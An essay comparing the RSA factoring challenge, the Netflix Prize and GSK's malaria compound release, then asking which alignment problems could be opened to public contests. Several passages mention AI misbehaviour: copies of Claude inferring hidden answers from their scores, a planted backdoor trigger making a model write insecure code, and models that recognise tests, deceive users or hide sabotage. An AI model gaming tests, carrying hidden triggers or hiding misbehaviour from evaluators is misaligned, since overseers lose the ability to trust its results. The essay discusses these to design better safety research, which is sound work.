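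Few research problems have answers this easy to check. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic posted AI-assisted proofs of several famous mathematical conjectures. Tom's Hardware reported that nobody had verified them and that doing so would take enormous work (*Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, 2026). A contest for proofs like these would need many expert judges, who might take longer to check the entries than the contest itself lasted.

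### From factoring records to safe keys

The company added RSA-155 to its list because 512-bit keys were popular, according to Kaliski (2005) in *RSA factoring challenge*. A team factored the number in August 1999, when keys of that size protected about 95% of internet commerce. *Security of E-commerce threatened by 512-bit Number Factorization* (Nieland, 1999) reports that figure and concludes that such keys were no longer safe even against a moderately powerful attacker.

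A record also helps researchers estimate how hard larger keys would be to break. The time the number field sieve takes grows roughly as:

work ∝ exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

This formula leaves out a correction term, so it gives only rough comparisons. By its estimate, a 768-bit number is about 6,000 times as hard to factor as a 512-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number is about 1,200 times as hard as a 768-bit one. A 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum for keys today, is roughly 200 billion times as hard as RSA-250.

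After factoring RSA-768 in 2009, Kleinjung and colleagues advised people to stop using 1,024-bit keys within three to four years. They thought an academic team might well factor one within a decade. That was too pessimistic, since no one had publicly done so by November 2026. The advice was still sensible, because replacing keys takes years and an attacker who stores encrypted messages today can read them once the key is factored.

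Estimates can also make keys look safer than they are. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, found that factoring a 795-bit number took significantly less computation than earlier records had led them to expect. Lu then cut the cost of the most expensive step about tenfold by moving it to GPUs, with help from AI coding agents, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). The whole computation cost about $414,000. Nadia Heninger, who worked on RSA-250, says researchers need regular records to keep key-size recommendations up to date.

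The contest measured only one kind of attack, factoring. In 2026 researchers forged some 1,024-bit RSA signatures without factoring, using 1,380 core-years of computing. Schneier (2026) points out that the attack works only on signatures without the formatting that most real systems add. A public contest also misses results that people keep secret. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI lab had found a fast way to factor, and the fact that some numbers on RSA's list were still unsolved couldn't disprove the rumours. The Anthropic paper that many people were waiting for turned out not to be about RSA.

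When a team broke a 512-bit key, RSA Data Security could tell customers to use a longer one, and it sold products that used longer keys. This made public failures less of a threat to the company. A lab that publishes an alignment failure usually has no comparable fix ready.

### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released 100,480,507 ratings, each from one to five stars, that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. Each rating came with its date and a number in place of the customer's name. Contestants had to predict about 2.8 million other ratings that Netflix kept hidden.

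Netflix scored the predictions by root mean squared error, or RMSE. To calculate it, one squares each error, takes the average and then takes the square root:

| Film | Real rating | Prediction | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 3 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| C | 4 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| D | 1 | 2.4 | −1.4 | 1.96 |

RMSE = √((0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 1.96) / 4) ≈ 0.75

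Film D accounts for 87% of the total because squaring gives large errors more weight. Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the ratings that decided the prize, so contestants had to lower that to about 0.857.

Netflix took precautions to keep contestants from tuning their predictions to the test. It split the hidden ratings into two halves without saying which was which, showed contestants their score on one half, and chose the winner by the score on the other. It also limited each team to one submission a day. Wen and colleagues needed similar precautions twenty years later, when copies of Claude worked out hidden answers from their scores.

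The most useful technique was matrix factorization. It gives each film and each customer a short list of numbers, which the computer learns from the ratings. One number might turn out to reflect how much action a film has and how much a customer likes action. The prediction is:

predicted rating = overall average + customer's tendency + film's tendency + match

Suppose the average rating is 3.6 stars, the customer usually rates 0.2 below average and the film usually gets 0.4 above average. The film's numbers are 0.9 for action and −0.2 for romance, and the customer's are 0.5 for action and −0.5 for romance. The match is 0.9 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−0.5) = 0.55, so the prediction is 3.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.55 = 4.35 stars.

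BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three earlier teams, won in September 2009 with an RMSE of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. The team blended hundreds of separate predictions, including some that allowed for changes in people's tastes over time. A rival team had the same score to four decimal places but submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

Netflix never used the winning blend. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering work. Netflix did use two methods from the team that had won a $50,000 progress prize in 2007, matrix factorization and a type of neural network. Together these reached an RMSE of about 0.88, about three quarters of the way to the target. By 2012 most customers were also streaming films, so Netflix could learn from what they watched and when they stopped, and predicting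 star ratings had become less important.

Netflix still got good value for $1 million, because thousands of teams had worked on its problem for almost three years and it owed most of them nothing. The rules required winners to publish their methods, so other companies benefited too. Members of one losing team founded a company in Hungary that sold recommendation software.

### How Netflix exposed its customers

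Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that someone who knew only a little about a Netflix customer could easily find that customer's record in the data, which Netflix thought it had made anonymous by removing names. They matched a few Netflix records to public reviews on the Internet Movie Database. The full records revealed apparent political preferences and other sensitive information that the reviewers hadn't chosen to make public.

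The attack works because few people have seen the same obscure films. If one customer in 1,000 has rated each of three such films, and the choices are independent, the expected number of customers who have rated all three is:

480,189 × (1/1,000)³ ≈ 0.0005

A record with all three therefore almost certainly belongs to the right person. Real tastes aren't independent, which makes the match a little less certain, but knowing the dates of the ratings makes it much more certain. Narayanan and Shmatikov calculated that eight ratings with approximate dates would identify 99% of the customers in the data, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

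A first version of this work had circulated in October 2006, the month the contest began. In 2009 Netflix nevertheless announced a second contest, whose data would include customers' ages, genders and postal codes. Four customers sued that December. One was a mother who had not told people she was a lesbian and feared that her film ratings would reveal it. The Federal Trade Commission also raised concerns, and in March 2010 Netflix cancelled the contest. It could not withdraw the original data, because thousands of people already had copies.

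### GSK's malaria compounds

In 2010 GSK used a public database to publish the structures and test results of 13,533 chemical compounds that could stop the malaria parasite from growing. Its scientists had tested about two million compounds on parasites in human blood cells and kept those that cut growth by at least 80% at a low dose.

It kept the rest of its library private. The compounds it released made up less than 1% of those it had tested:

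13,533 / 2,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

The other 99% of the compounds might be useful against cancer or diabetes, so a competitor would have liked to see them. Researchers would have too, because knowing which similar compounds fail helps chemists work out why one succeeds.

GSK gave up almost no profit by releasing the malaria compounds. Most people who catch malaria are poor, and the governments and charities that buy drugs for them need low prices. As a hypothetical example, a malaria drug that costs $300 million to develop and earns $20 million a year for ten years loses $100 million, so the exclusive right to develop it is worth nothing to a company that wants a profit. A diabetes drug that costs the same and earns $500 million a year over the same period would make $4.7 billion, and no company would give away promising compounds for it. Releasing the malaria compounds improved GSK's reputation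 and gave others a chance to find a drug that GSK probably wouldn't have found alone.

GSK later published compounds active against three related parasites, which cause sleeping sickness, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis (Peña, Manzano and colleagues, 2015, *New Compound Sets Identified from High Throughput Phenotypic Screening*). These diseases also mostly affect poor people.

### What researchers did with the compounds

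Researchers need a physical sample of a compound to test it, not just its structure in a database. *CRIMALDDI*, a research agenda for new malaria drugs, lists getting enough of each compound as one of the problems that followed the release. GSK did send samples to some groups, one of which tested the set against five of the parasite's enzymes, according to *Biochemical Screening of Five Protein Kinases from Plasmodium falciparum*. Medicines for Malaria Venture, a nonprofit, also chose 400 compounds from the published sets and mailed them free to about 200 research groups.

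Choosing which compounds to work on was also hard. GSK, Novartis and St Jude Children's Research Hospital had together published 20,000 to 25,000 promising structures, but the field could afford to develop only a few tens of them. Without a shared record of who was working on which compound, several groups could easily spend years on the same one.

A published result could also be wrong. *Novel 2-Phenoxyanilide Congeners Derived from a Hit Structure of the TCAMS* describes several new versions of a GSK compound that had seemed to work at very low doses. The researchers couldn't confirm that either the original or the new versions were as potent as expected. They had to make and test the chemicals to learn this, whereas a wrong answer to RSA's challenge could have been detected in a moment.

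GSK's initial choice of what to test also limited what outsiders could easily find in its free results. Garcia-Bustos and Gamo (2011), two GSK scientists, write in *Phenotypic Screens, Chemical Genomics, and Antimalarial Lead Discovery* that drug companies deliberately fill their libraries with certain kinds of molecule. They think the published hits surely don't represent every way of attacking the parasite.

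Some of the compounds led to useful science. Open Source Malaria, a project that publishes its laboratory notes as it works, took up one called OSM-S-106. *Reaction hijacking inhibition of Plasmodium falciparum asparagine tRNA synthetase* later reported that this compound disables an enzyme the parasite uses to make proteins. In 2019 a team led from the University of Glasgow reported that another GSK compound, TCMDC-135051, blocks an enzyme the parasite needs at several stages of its life. GSK's staff also retested the set for compounds that stop the parasite from spreading through mosquitoes. *Hundreds of dual-stage antimalarial molecules discovered by a functional gametocyte screen* (Miguel-Blanco, 2017) lists 405 confirmed hits.

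These are starting points for drugs, and no medicine from GSK's set seems to have reached patients by late 2026. The Novartis screen led to ganaplacide and the St Jude's screen to SJ733, both of which have reached human trials. The discoverers and their partners did much of the development of both drugs themselves. This suggests that publishing a promising compound isn't enough unless someone also pays for the years of work that follow.

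### What made the contests work

| | RSA | Netflix | GSK |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to check an answer | One multiplication | Automatic scoring against hidden ratings | Laboratory tests, then trials in people |
| Risk from the released data | None, since the numbers protected no real messages | Exposed customers' private tastes | Low, with no patient data |
| What the company could lose | Confidence in short keys | A small advantage in recommendations | Very little profit |
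| Use of the results | Evidence for choosing key lengths | Two early methods, but not the winning blend | Further screening and early drug research |

RSA and Netflix could accept entries from anyone because the entries were easy to check. RSA didn't have to consider contestants' credentials, since a wrong answer did it no harm. GSK had no quick test for a good drug, so it published its data without running a contest, and other people had to find funding to test their ideas.

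But easy checking doesn't guarantee useful answers. Netflix could measure prediction error (RMSE) to four decimal places, but the last few hundredths of improvement turned out to have little value to its business. RSA avoided this problem because its contest set the same task an attacker would face. An open contest therefore works best when answers are quick to check and the check closely matches what the sponsor wants to know.

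### Which alignment problems could go to everyone

A measurable failure in an open-weight model is the closest match to RSA's numbers. A lab could train a small public model to write insecure code whenever it sees a secret phrase, then offer a prize for finding the phrase. Contestants might search for months, but the lab could check an answer in minutes by running 200 coding tasks with the phrase and 200 without it. If the model wrote insecure code in 180 of the tasks with the phrase and 3 of those without it, the phrase would clearly be a trigger. However, methods that find a planted fault might not find one that arose naturally. OpenAI's 2025 contest for flaws in gpt-oss-20b avoided this problem by asking for real faults, but it needed expert judges to decide which ones mattered.

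Other problems look more like the Netflix Prize. A lab could publish transcripts of AI agents at work, withhold the labels showing which agents were deceiving their users, and automatically score contestants on how many they identify. But contestants might learn the labelers' habits, or learn to spot deception only in a model that is bad at it. The lab should use real customers' transcripts only with their consent, because people reveal far more about themselves to chatbots than by rating films.

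GSK's release suggests that labs should look for data they can release that has little commercial value. A lab could publish thousands of examples of a retired model misbehaving, along with the training records, and this would help its rivals much less than the same data for its current model. Researchers would still need money to follow up the examples. The lab would also have to remove any examples that work against newer models. GSK didn't have this problem, because a list of malaria compounds is of little use to criminals.

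These arrangements are all poorly suited to judging whether a future AI system is trustworthy. Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, and researchers don't agree on what evidence would settle the question. Even after a lab has built the system, it might behave well because it recognises the tests. A contestant who caught it sabotaging its own safety training would prove that it wasn't trustworthy, but if 1,000 contestants found nothing, it might be trustworthy or might be good at hiding its misbehaviour.

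Researchers can learn more from an unbroken RSA number than from a failed search for deception in an AI system. They know roughly how much work the best public method needs to factor an RSA number, so they can say that a 2,048-bit key is far beyond that method. Nobody has a similar formula for how hard it should be to catch a deceptive AI system, so nobody can say how much searching would be enough.

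A lab could still open up parts of the question, for example by publishing its argument that a model is safe to release and paying outsiders for any serious mistake they find in that argument. Someone would have to decide which mistakes are serious, and if the lab chose the judges, contestants would have good reason to distrust decisions in the lab's favour.
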